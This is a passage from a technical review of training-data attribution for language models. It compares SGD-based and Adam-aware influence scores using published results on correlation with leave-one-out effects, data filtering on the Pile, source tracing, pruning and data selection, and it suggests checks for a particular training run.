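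Ding and colleagues repeated the test at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³. The Adam-aware formula's correlation stayed above 0.96, while the SGD formula's was lower and unstable. The SGD correlation probably varied because each learning rate led to different parameters and second moments. The learning rate by itself should hardly change the correlation, because for a fixed model and optimiser state it multiplies every one-step effect by nearly the same number. Numerical noise is an unlikely cause, since it would have hurt the Adam-aware formula too. A single figure such as 0.84 may therefore not apply to another run.

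Earlier evidence for the SGD formula shows that it is accurate for SGD steps, but doesn't cover the steps an AdamW run takes. In the conference version of their paper, Wang and colleagues compared their in-run scores for GPT-2 at training step 3,500 with Shapley values estimated directly from 1,000 random orderings of a batch of 16. The typical error was only about 0.0003, but they defined the utility as the effect of an SGD step.

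### Fidelity over a whole training run

Deng and colleagues test the mismatch most directly, because they compare two formulas that both follow an example's effect to the end of training. AdamW-influence uses AdamW's update rule, and SGD-influence uses SGD's. The study evaluates both against the measured TSLOO effect.

| Model | Training data | Steps | Examples removed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
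| Fully connected network (MLP), 13,000 parameters | Handwritten digits | 78 | 200 | 500 |
| Convolutional network (CNN), 50,000 parameters | Handwritten digits | 78 | 200 | 500 |
| GPT-2 | Wikipedia text | 48 | 50 | 256 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Instructions and answers | 64 | 50 | 256 |

For each query, they computed Spearman's ρ between the estimated and measured effects of the removed examples, then averaged over the queries. The next table gives the results for models trained with AdamW. The last column is the gain from matching the optimiser, divided by the gap between SGD-influence's correlation and a perfect correlation of 1. This ratio is only a rough guide, because correlations don't add up as errors do.

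| Model | Learning rate | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence | Share of the gap to 1 closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 10⁻² | 0.023 | 0.043 | 2% |
| MLP | 10⁻³ | 0.075 | 0.205 | 14% |
| MLP | 10⁻⁴ | 0.242 | 0.294 | 7% |
| MLP | 10⁻⁵ | 0.715 | 0.786 | 25% |
| MLP | 10⁻⁶ | 0.833 | 0.948 | 69% |
| CNN | 10⁻² | 0.027 | 0.048 | 2% |
| CNN | 10⁻³ | 0.015 | 0.090 | 8% |
| CNN | 10⁻⁴ | 0.122 | 0.511 | 44% |
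| CNN | 10⁻⁵ | 0.526 | 0.791 | 56% |
| CNN | 10⁻⁶ | 0.523 | 0.767 | 51% |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.372 | 0.734 | 58% |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.432 | 0.825 | 69% |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁵ | 0.480 | 0.842 | 70% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.156 | 0.276 | 14% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.197 | 0.342 | 18% |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.330 | 0.665 | 50% |

AdamW-influence did better than SGD-influence in every row. For GPT-2 at 10⁻⁵, the gain of 0.36 is more than 20 times the variation that Deng and colleagues report across five repeats. The evidence is weaker for Llama at the highest learning rate, where the gain is 0.12 and the reported variation is 0.047 for AdamW-influence and 0.019 for SGD-influence.

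If scores and true effects are again assumed to be jointly normal, the top 5% of examples by SGD-influence for GPT-2 at 10⁻⁵ would include about 24% of the examples with the largest true effects, compared with about 56% for AdamW-influence. Percentage improvements are less informative. The largest in the table is 500%, for the CNN at 10⁻³, but the correlation rises only from 0.015 to 0.090, so neither score would be of much use.

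The number of steps matters as well as the learning rate. Deng and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on either 512 or 1,024 longer blocks of text.

| Learning rate | Steps | SGD-influence | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 48 | 0.321 | 0.672 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 96 | 0.158 | 0.327 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 48 | 0.420 | 0.810 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 96 | 0.393 | 0.785 |

Doubling the run length roughly halved both correlations at the higher rate but barely changed them at the lower one. In all four rows, AdamW-influence scored about twice as high as SGD-influence, but matching the optimiser doesn't prevent the decline in longer runs. The longest run had only 96 steps, so these experiments can't show how accurate either formula would be over a full pre-training run.

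The highest correlations, 0.948 and 0.833, also come from models that had hardly trained. With the settings used for the MLP, Adam moves a parameter by at most about the learning rate in each step. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, no parameter can move by more than about 0.00008 in 78 steps, so the network is still almost random. The GPT-2 runs are more realistic because they continue training an existing model. In the Llama runs, the learning rates would have reached only about 64% of their listed values, because training ends after 64 of the schedule's 100 warm-up steps.

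The GPT-2 results also provide little evidence about ranking within a batch. With 50 removed examples over 48 steps, or about one per step, the correlations mostly compare examples from different steps. SGD-influence can misrank examples from different steps even if it ranks those within each batch well. Gradients may be much larger at some steps than at others, and Adam, unlike SGD, evens out these differences. Momentum also reduces the weight of examples near the end of the run, which make up a large share of such a short run.

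### The reverse test

AdamW-influence might have done better for a reason unrelated to the optimiser, such as using more information from the run. To rule this out, Deng and colleagues trained the two small networks with SGD and scored them with both formulas.

| Learning rate | MLP: SGD-influence | MLP: AdamW-influence | CNN: SGD-influence | CNN: AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.349 | 0.015 | 0.389 | 0.042 |
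| 10⁻³ | 0.707 | 0.047 | 0.808 | 0.036 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.939 | 0.447 | 0.599 | 0.061 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.968 | 0.746 | 0.613 | 0.461 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.969 | 0.833 | 0.616 | 0.480 |

On SGD-trained models, SGD-influence did better than AdamW-influence in every case. AdamW-influence is therefore not better in general, and using it on an SGD-trained model is as serious a mistake as using SGD-influence on an AdamW-trained one.

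The MLP's results at 10⁻⁶ also suggest how much the SGD and AdamW rankings differ. Each formula reached 0.833 on the model trained with the other optimiser and at least 0.948 on the model trained with its own. Since the matched scores are almost correct, the correlation between the SGD and AdamW scores should be close to 0.83. For the CNN, the mismatched results were 0.523 and 0.480. The matched results were too low to support the same inference, but the rankings probably differ more than they do for the MLP.

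The same learning rate moves a model by different amounts under SGD and AdamW, so these tables don't show that SGD-trained models are easier to attribute. At a learning rate of 10⁻³, SGD-influence reached 0.707 on the SGD-trained MLP, while AdamW-influence reached only 0.205 on the AdamW-trained one. A fair comparison would match how far the two models moved.

The CNN trained with SGD is also an exception to the rule that lower learning rates help. SGD-influence fell from 0.808 at 10⁻³ to about 0.6 at the lower rates, and Deng and colleagues don't explain why. Their CNN experiments use a mask that drops some of the weights. This may limit the scores, but it wouldn't by itself explain why they were higher at 10⁻³.

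### Why the mismatch matters more at low learning rates

Deng and colleagues found that lower learning rates generally make SGD-influence more accurate for AdamW-trained models, but that optimiser mismatch then accounts for a larger share of the error. These findings can both be true because the score has two main sources of error, and the mismatch error, unlike the other, does not shrink relative to the effect being estimated.

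In a run short enough that later steps hardly change an example's effect, that effect is roughly proportional to the learning rate. The error from leaving out Adam's rescaling is too, so it stays the same fraction of the effect when the learning rate changes. The error from treating training as linear grows with the square of the change in the parameters, so as a fraction of the effect it is proportional to the learning rate.

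The table gives made-up errors as multiples of an example's true effect.

| Learning rate | Error from mismatch | Error from linearisation | Total | Share from mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 20% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 71% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.52 | 96% |

The SGD-based score improves as the total falls, but the total can't fall below 0.5. Once it reaches 0.5, only changing the formula would help. The AdamW-trained CNN shows such a limit, with SGD-influence at 0.526 for 10⁻⁵ and 0.523 for 10⁻⁶. AdamW-influence also levelled off, but at almost 0.8.

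At high learning rates, linearisation error becomes a bigger problem than the optimiser mismatch. For the MLP at a learning rate of 10⁻², matching the formula to the optimiser raised the correlation only from 0.023 to 0.043, because linearisation had already made both scores inaccurate. A small gain from matching the optimiser therefore doesn't prove that the mismatch is harmless, since another source of error may simply be larger.

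Deng and colleagues' measure of the shares probably exaggerates the mismatch for anyone who needs only a ranking. They divide up the absolute error of each score, and the SGD formula gives scores on the wrong scale because it leaves out Adam's denominators. Scores in perfect order but 100 times too small would count as 99% wrong, although their rank correlation would be 1. The last column of the AdamW results avoids this problem by using only ranks, and it shows broadly the same trend, with exceptions such as the MLP at 10⁻⁴.

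### How to test a particular run

The published correlations vary too much to predict how well the SGD formula will work on a new model. Three checks can help predict this, and it makes sense to start with the one that takes the least compute.

A saved optimiser state contains v for every parameter, so the spread of √v can be checked from it. For parameter i, sᵢ is the square root of the bias-corrected vᵢ, plus ε. A wide spread in sᵢ is only a warning that SGD-based and rescaled scores may differ, because its effect depends on the query's gradient, u, which takes one backward pass to compute. Given u, the simple model from earlier predicts that the correlation r between the two sets of scores equals the cosine between u and the vector with entries sᵢuᵢ.

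If Adam's denominator is 10⁻⁵ for some parameters and 10⁻⁴ for the rest, the prediction depends on how much of the query's squared gradient lies on the parameters with the smaller denominator.

| Share on small denominators | Predicted r |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.996 |
| 50% | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.58 |

Since real gradient entries are correlated, it is safer to compute both the SGD-based and Adam-based scores for a few hundred training examples and compare them. If they agree almost perfectly for typical queries, Adam's rescaling is unlikely to matter. This check doesn't cover momentum or later steps.

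The scores can be tested against explicit Adam steps, starting from a checkpoint with its parameters, m and v, and a batch from the training data. One Adam step uses the full batch, and another removes one example's gradient but keeps the original divisor and any gradient clipping. The difference in the query's loss after the two steps is the example's immediate effect. This is repeated for every example in several batches, always from the same saved state. The rank correlation between these effects and each formula's scores should be calculated separately for each batch, because pooling the batches would mix ranking errors with differences between steps.

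The effects may be too small to measure by subtracting two losses. In single precision, a loss near 3 can change only in steps of about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷, and removing one example can easily have a smaller effect. Wang and colleagues ran into a similar difficulty when the relative error of their first-order approximation rose from under 5% at a learning rate of 10⁻³ to under 10% at 10⁻⁴, although theory predicts that it should fall. They attribute this to the tiny loss changes in the denominator and to numerical error. Double precision helps, as does taking the dot product of the query's gradient with the difference between the two parameter updates. The dot product avoids subtracting nearly equal losses but leaves out the curvature of the query's loss.

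**A small TSLOO check is worth running** because it is the only one of the three that measures what remains of an example's effect after further training. It involves rerunning a stretch of training with one example missing from the first step, then recording the query's loss at the end. This requires a checkpoint, the order of the batches and the state of the random number generators. Removing ten examples from each of five batches, one at a time, and following each removal for 100 steps takes 5,000 training steps, or 5% of a run of 100,000 steps. The scores should cover the same stretch, and the two formulas should differ only in their optimiser.

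Fifty removals give only a rough estimate of the correlation between scores and measured effects. If the measured correlation is 0.5, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.26 to 0.68, and with 200 removals it is still 0.39 to 0.60. Adding queries doesn't solve this, because they all share the same removed examples. To compare two formulas, one can resample the removed examples many times and compute the difference between the two correlations each time. This difference is usually more stable than either correlation alone.

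The check also needs a baseline of repeat runs with nothing removed. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order each time, so identical runs may end with slightly different losses. Deng and colleagues found that such errors were small in their experiments, but they may not be small in a larger model. If the noise is independent of the effects, the highest Pearson correlation that even a perfect score could reach is

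√(1 − variance between repeat runs / variance of the measured effects)

If noise makes up half the variance of the measured effects, a score's correlation with them is limited to 0.71, so 0.6 is a good result. Running every calculation in a fixed order makes all the repeated runs identical, which hides the effect of rounding. Adding random changes about the size of a rounding error to the starting parameters reveals it again.

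If AdamW-influence clearly outperforms SGD-influence in this check, the mismatch is worth correcting. If both do badly even though the noise limit is high, changing the optimiser in the formula won't be enough. Repeating the check over a shorter stretch of 10 or 20 steps would show whether the scores are at least reliable there.

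## Whether the mismatch matters for selecting, pruning and tracing data

Developers mostly use attribution scores to choose which examples to train on or remove, and to identify which documents a model learned something from. Rough scores can be good enough for these purposes.

Suppose a developer keeps the 5% of examples with the highest scores, and that scores and true effects follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r. The chosen examples' average benefit over a random choice is then r times what perfect scores would achieve. At r = 0.84, the correlation that Ding and colleagues found for the SGD formula within one Adam run, the selection includes only about 54% of the true top 5% but achieves 84% of the possible benefit, because most of the wrongly chosen examples are nearly as good as the ones they replace. For the GPT-2 runs at the lowest learning rate, selecting by SGD-influence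 would achieve about half of the possible benefit, and selecting by AdamW-influence about 85%.

Data selected with one model's gradients can even work for training another model. Xia and colleagues used gradients from Llama-2-7B to choose data for Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B. The table shows results averaged over MMLU, TydiQA and BBH after training on 5% of the data.

| Trained model | Random choice | Gradients from the same model | Gradients from Llama-2-7B |
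|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 51.1 | 53.1 | 54.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 57.1 | 59.4 | 59.4 |

If selecting data with another model's gradients works this well, a formula derived for another optimiser might work too. But another model's gradients don't always beat random selection. When data for Llama-2-7B was selected with gradients from each of three small Pythia models, the TydiQA scores were 48.7, 53.0 and 51.7, compared with 52.7 for random selection.

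SGD-based scores are easiest to justify in practice when the optimiser state is missing or the queries come later. Otherwise, Adam-aware scores for single steps take almost no extra time to compute.

### Removing harmful text from the Pile

The main evidence for the proxy comes from Wang and colleagues, who scored their AdamW-trained GPT-2 with the SGD formula and then used the scores. They trained the model with β₂ = 0.95, batches of 16 and gradient clipping.

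In the filtering test, a model was trained for 20,000 steps on a random subset of the Pile with about 10 billion tokens, with the Pile's validation set as the query. Roughly 16% of the texts had negative scores, and a model retrained without them reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps. The first-order and second-order scores gave similar savings.

Removing texts at random wouldn't change the mix of data, so the original run is a reasonable control. The result is good evidence that SGD-based scores can find harmful text in an AdamW-trained model's training data.

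However, this kind of filter needs only the sign of each score. In 20,000 steps, the model trains on 320,000 blocks of text out of nearly 10 million, so almost every block gets its score from a single step. Any positive factor shared by the whole batch, such as the learning rate, leaves the signs unchanged. The SGD formula also avoids the history term that can flip signs in the Adam-aware version.

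Some of the removed texts were also clearly low quality, and a crude score may be enough to find those. Influence functions that used only GPT-2's last layer also sped up training, though slightly less. Wang and colleagues did not run the filter with Adam's rescaling, so we can't tell from the experiment how much benefit is lost by using the proxy.

Wang and colleagues' conclusions about timing depend more on the optimiser. They added up the scores of each data source over the first 10,000 steps, using a mathematical text as the query. ArXiv papers contributed far more than their share of the data would suggest, while general web pages helped only in the first few steps. The average score per text also shrank towards zero, which they interpret as later data contributing less.

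SGD-based scores are fairly safe for comparing data sources within the same training steps, because errors for individual texts partly average out. They are riskier for comparing early and late steps. If gradients shrink during training, the scores shrink with them, but Adam's updates shrink less, so the scores may understate the influence of late data.

### Tracing a text to its source

Another test checks whether a score can find the training text behind a query. Wang and colleagues picked a training text and had GPT-4 write queries that were progressively less similar to it, from a passage containing an exact copy to one that shared only its general topic. They recorded the original text's rank among about 320,000 training texts, where a lower number is better. Ding and colleagues repeated the test with about 1,000 candidates, using short Wikipedia passages and DistilGPT-2, an 82-million-parameter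 model.

| Query | SGD-based score, 320,000 texts (Wang and colleagues) | SGD-based score, 1,000 texts (Ding and colleagues) | Adam-aware score, 1,000 texts (Ding and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an exact copy | 1 | 166.4 | 3.4 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 150.0 | 6.6 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 32.3 | 192.6 | 96.6 |
| Similar topic | 145.6 | 233.0 | 69.4 |

In the smaller experiment, the Adam-aware score is much better than the SGD formula. But the SGD formula did far worse there than in the larger experiment, where it found exact copies among 320 times as many texts. So its poor results in the smaller experiment can't be a general property of SGD-based scores.

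Text length may explain part of the difference. Ding and colleagues trained on lines averaging about 35 tokens, and Wang and colleagues used blocks of 1,024. The gradients of short lines can vary a lot in norm, and a dot product then tends to rank the same few lines near the top for every query. Ding and colleagues' influence function results fit this explanation, because the source's average rank stayed between 141 and 153 whether the query copied the source or only shared its topic.

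Adam's rescaling could reduce this problem by giving less weight to the parameters that dominate every gradient and more to those for rare names. But Ding and colleagues don't say, in describing the test, whether the SGD-based scores came from the Adam-trained model or from a separate SGD run. Their Adam-aware score also ranked the source higher for queries on a similar topic than for heavy paraphrases, which suggests the averages are noisy.

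As in the tests of TrackStar, a plain text search was often better at finding similar text. In the larger experiment, BM25 gave the source an average rank of 1.6 for heavy paraphrases, compared with 32.3 for the SGD-based score. BM25 failed only when the query shared a topic but few words with the source, which then had an average rank of about 20,900.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether high-scoring texts came from the same source as the query. For GitHub queries, the 1,000 texts with the highest SGD-based scores included 30.5 times as many GitHub texts as a random choice would, compared with 18.8 times for BM25 and 17.9 times for influence functions. For legal queries, BM25 did far better, at 72.6 times compared with 14.6 for the SGD-based score. The SGD formula is therefore good enough for some searches of this kind, but the test doesn't measure whether the retrieved texts changed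 the model.

### A pruning test that changes two things at once

Ding and colleagues also pruned training data for DistilBERT, a small language model that learned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They scored 5,000 examples from the SST-2 dataset, removed the lowest-scoring ones, and trained again. The table gives the accuracy on 872 validation examples, averaged over three random seeds. The gain is this accuracy minus the accuracy after removing the same number of examples at random.

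| Share removed | AdamW: random | AdamW: lowest scores | Gain (points) | SGD: random | SGD: lowest scores | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.0% | 88.8% | 1.7 | 81.3% | 83.9% | 2.6 |
| 20% | 86.8% | 87.2% | 0.4 | 77.1% | 82.3% | 5.2 |
| 30% | 86.0% | 86.8% | 0.8 | 67.6% | 71.2% | 3.6 |

They conclude that SGD-based pruning is less stable and that using SGD-based scores in Adam training can give weaker results. But in the SGD half of the experiment, they also trained the final models with SGD, and those models were much less accurate even when the removed examples were random. The lower accuracies therefore reflect the training optimiser as much as the choice of examples.

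Pruning by score helped more in the SGD half at every level. The SGD models had more room to improve because they appear not to have finished learning, so the larger gain doesn't mean that SGD-based scores are better. Every run made five passes over the remaining data, so removing 30% of the examples instead of 10% also cut training from about 1,400 steps to 1,100. When the examples were removed at random, this change lowered accuracy by 13.7 points for the SGD models and only 1.0 for the AdamW models.

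The gains under AdamW are also small. A gain of 0.4 points is about three validation examples out of 872, and 0.8 points is about seven.

The experiment shows that each formula can be used to choose which examples to remove when it matches the training optimiser. It doesn't test the SGD formula as a proxy for AdamW. That would require scoring an AdamW run with the SGD formula, removing the lowest-scoring examples and training again with AdamW.

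### Selecting data during AdamW training

Deng and colleagues test SGD-based selection for AdamW-trained models. At each step, their online method draws a batch of candidates, estimates how training on each one would change the query's loss K steps later, and trains only on the highest-scoring ones. With K = 0, the estimate covers only the current step. Their offline method completes a full training run, scores every example by its effect on the final model, and retrains from scratch on the best ones.

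One experiment fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 1% of Tulu 3, a collection of instructions and answers, with 16 TydiQA questions as queries. The online methods looked two steps ahead (K = 2) and chose from batches of eight. The table shows perplexity on the TydiQA test set, which is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Scoring method | All parameters, 50% kept | All parameters, 80% kept | LoRA, 50% kept | LoRA, 80% kept |
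|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 ± 0.063 | 2.175 ± 0.081 | 1.955 ± 0.027 | 1.910 ± 0.065 |
| SGD-influence, online | 2.029 ± 0.034 | 2.055 ± 0.077 | 1.810 ± 0.026 | 1.872 ± 0.016 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 ± 0.021 | 1.939 ± 0.017 | 1.868 ± 0.028 | 1.872 ± 0.061 |
| AdamW-influence, online | 1.886 ± 0.045 | 1.933 ± 0.018 | 1.764 ± 0.021 | 1.859 ± 0.012 |

Online AdamW-influence did best in every column, but its lead over online SGD-influence varies. The next table compares that lead with the two methods' combined variation, the square root of the sum of their squared ± values.

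| Setting | Lead of AdamW-influence | Combined variation | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All parameters, 50% kept | 0.143 | 0.056 | 2.5 |
| All parameters, 80% kept | 0.122 | 0.079 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, 50% kept | 0.046 | 0.033 | 1.4 |
| LoRA, 80% kept | 0.013 | 0.020 | 0.7 |

Only the first lead is clear, at 0.07 less average loss, or 7% lower perplexity. The second and third probably favour AdamW-influence but could be partly chance, and the last is within the error bars. On the 16 questions used for selection, the leads were 0.107 and 0.081 with all parameters trained, but only 0.022 and 0.007 with LoRA, and both LoRA leads are well within the variation.

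The more of the data a method keeps, the less the choice of formula can change the selection. If a method keeps six of eight candidates, the selections from even two opposite rankings share at least four, but if it keeps only four, they may share none.

The smaller leads with LoRA fit the earlier argument that the optimiser matters less when the embedding table and output layer stay frozen. But Deng and colleagues also used different learning rates, 4 × 10⁻⁵ when training all parameters and 3 × 10⁻³ with LoRA, so the difference may have another cause.

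Matching the optimiser doesn't always make up for the errors of a long look-ahead. With LoRA, online SGD-influence, which looks only a short way ahead, beat offline AdamW-influence when the methods kept half the data and tied with it when they kept 80%. When all parameters were trained, offline AdamW-influence did better on the test set at both fractions.

The online methods had other advantages over the offline method. They scored examples with the current model, and Deng and colleagues chose K by validation performance, whereas the offline method had no such setting to tune. TracIn's poor results do not isolate the effect of the optimiser, because TracIn also ignores later steps.

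The best look-ahead, K, depends on the learning rate. Deng and colleagues tried K values of 2, 5, 10 and 25 on a small digit-recognition network. The best value was 5 at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. A lower learning rate keeps the linear approximation accurate for longer, so the method can account for more of an example's later effects.

Online AdamW-influence also beat online SGD-influence on two digit-recognition networks and on Llama trained with another instruction dataset, Alpaca. This is the best evidence that the mismatch can make selection worse in practice. But the Llama comparison doesn't include random selection, so we can't tell what share of the benefit the SGD formula loses, or whether SGD-based selection helped at all.

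### Why benchmark accuracy is a weak test

In the LESS comparison, Adam's update beat the SGD formula by 0.8 points on average, which Xia and colleagues present as support for the Adam version. But they also report a second Adam result, from a test of how many numbers to keep from each gradient. With the same full warm-up, the same 5% of the data and the default 8,192 numbers, the Adam version averaged 49.7, the same as the SGD formula. Its advantage over the SGD formula is therefore no larger than the difference between its own two results.

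| Benchmark | SGD formula | Adam formula, first result | Adam formula, second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 50.9 | 51.6 | 51.1 |
| TydiQA | 58.1 | 57.9 | 56.6 |
| BBH | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.3 |
| Average | 49.7 | 50.5 | 49.7 |

Adam's formula did better on BBH both times, so it may help slightly on some tasks. But the experiment isn't enough to establish this, and it uses LoRA, which may make the two formulas more alike.

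Benchmarks can also hide real differences between scores. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compared LESS's gradient vectors with two simpler ways of representing text, one using the model's internal activations and the other using a separate sentence encoder. For each method, they sorted a pool of instructions by similarity to the queries, divided it into ten groups, and trained Llama-2-7B on 500 examples from each group.

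With LESS's vectors, training on groups less similar to the queries led to a higher query loss. The other two methods showed no consistent pattern. But a lower query loss did not always mean better benchmark results. The group the sentence encoder ranked most similar beat LESS's top group on four of the five tasks, despite a much higher query loss.

Gradient scores estimate changes in loss, so loss is the better measure for comparing two optimisers' score formulas. Deng and colleagues' perplexities, which are computed from loss, are therefore more informative for this comparison than LESS's benchmark results.

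The rule that turns scores into a selection matters too. LESS ranks each example by its best match to any query, which may favour a few queries. Nayak and colleagues found that, with the same vectors, this rule did worse than the alternatives on three of five tasks. At small budgets, selecting the closest remaining example for each query in turn usually worked better.

The advantage of any selection method over random selection also tends to shrink as the selected set grows. Nayak and colleagues tested sets of 500 to 10,000 examples and found that random selection often caught up at the larger sizes. They also proved an upper bound on how much the best selection can outperform random sampling, and this bound falls as the set grows.

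LESS compared the SGD and Adam formulas using about 13,500 examples, more than the largest of these sets. A comparison with 500 or 1,000 examples would probably be more sensitive. It should use the same selection rule for both formulas, include a random selection, and measure query loss as well as benchmark accuracy.

### Training with SGD so that the formula fits

Another way to remove the mismatch is to train with SGD instead of Adam. Credit then divides cleanly among the examples, even with momentum, but SGD may produce a worse model.

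For instruction tuning, Xia and colleagues found that it was. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a random quarter of their data with each optimiser.

| Benchmark | Before fine-tuning | After SGD | After Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.6 | 45.5 | 47.2 |
| TydiQA | 46.4 | 47.3 | 53.1 |
| BBH | 38.3 | 39.2 | 40.4 |
| Average | 43.4 | 44.0 | 46.9 |

SGD achieved only about a sixth of Adam's average improvement. Most of the difference comes from TydiQA, while the difference on BBH is smaller than the variation between Adam runs. The comparison doesn't rule out that SGD improved the model so little because its learning rate was too low. It shows that replacing Adam with SGD can make a model much worse, but not that this would still happen if SGD were well tuned.

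Later work on pre-training finds that the gap between SGD and Adam depends heavily on batch size. Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025), in *Is your batch size the problem?*, tuned both optimisers extensively and found that SGD with momentum can perform similarly to Adam when batches are small. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) reports that SGD is competitive at very small batch sizes even without momentum or weight decay. Training with plain SGD removes most of the complications that Adam adds to attribution, and it saves memory because it stores no running averages.

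Very small batches also make it simpler to divide credit among training examples, but they make it hard to use many processors efficiently, as large training runs need to do. A developer training a large model may therefore have to choose between speed and a simpler attribution formula.

Reinforcement learning may be a better fit for SGD. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) studies training with verifiable rewards, in which a language model gets a reward when an automatic check finds its answers correct. Removing AdamW's first moment, its second moment or both matched or improved on AdamW's results. The paper argues that this kind of training benefits less from AdamW than supervised fine-tuning does, which would be consistent with Xia and colleagues' result.

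However, using SGD doesn't make attribution exact in this setting. The model generates its own training data, so removing one example can change the answers it produces later, but TSLOO and the unrolling methods assume that later batches stay the same.

The actual updates can also differ from those in the formula. *Do We Need Adam?* reports that SGD left most parameters unchanged, although no rule encouraged this. Gradients in a large network are rarely exactly zero, so rounding probably removed many of the smallest changes. The dot product would still count those parameters. Comparing the recorded parameter changes with −η times the gradient would show whether the formula matches such a run before it is used for scoring.
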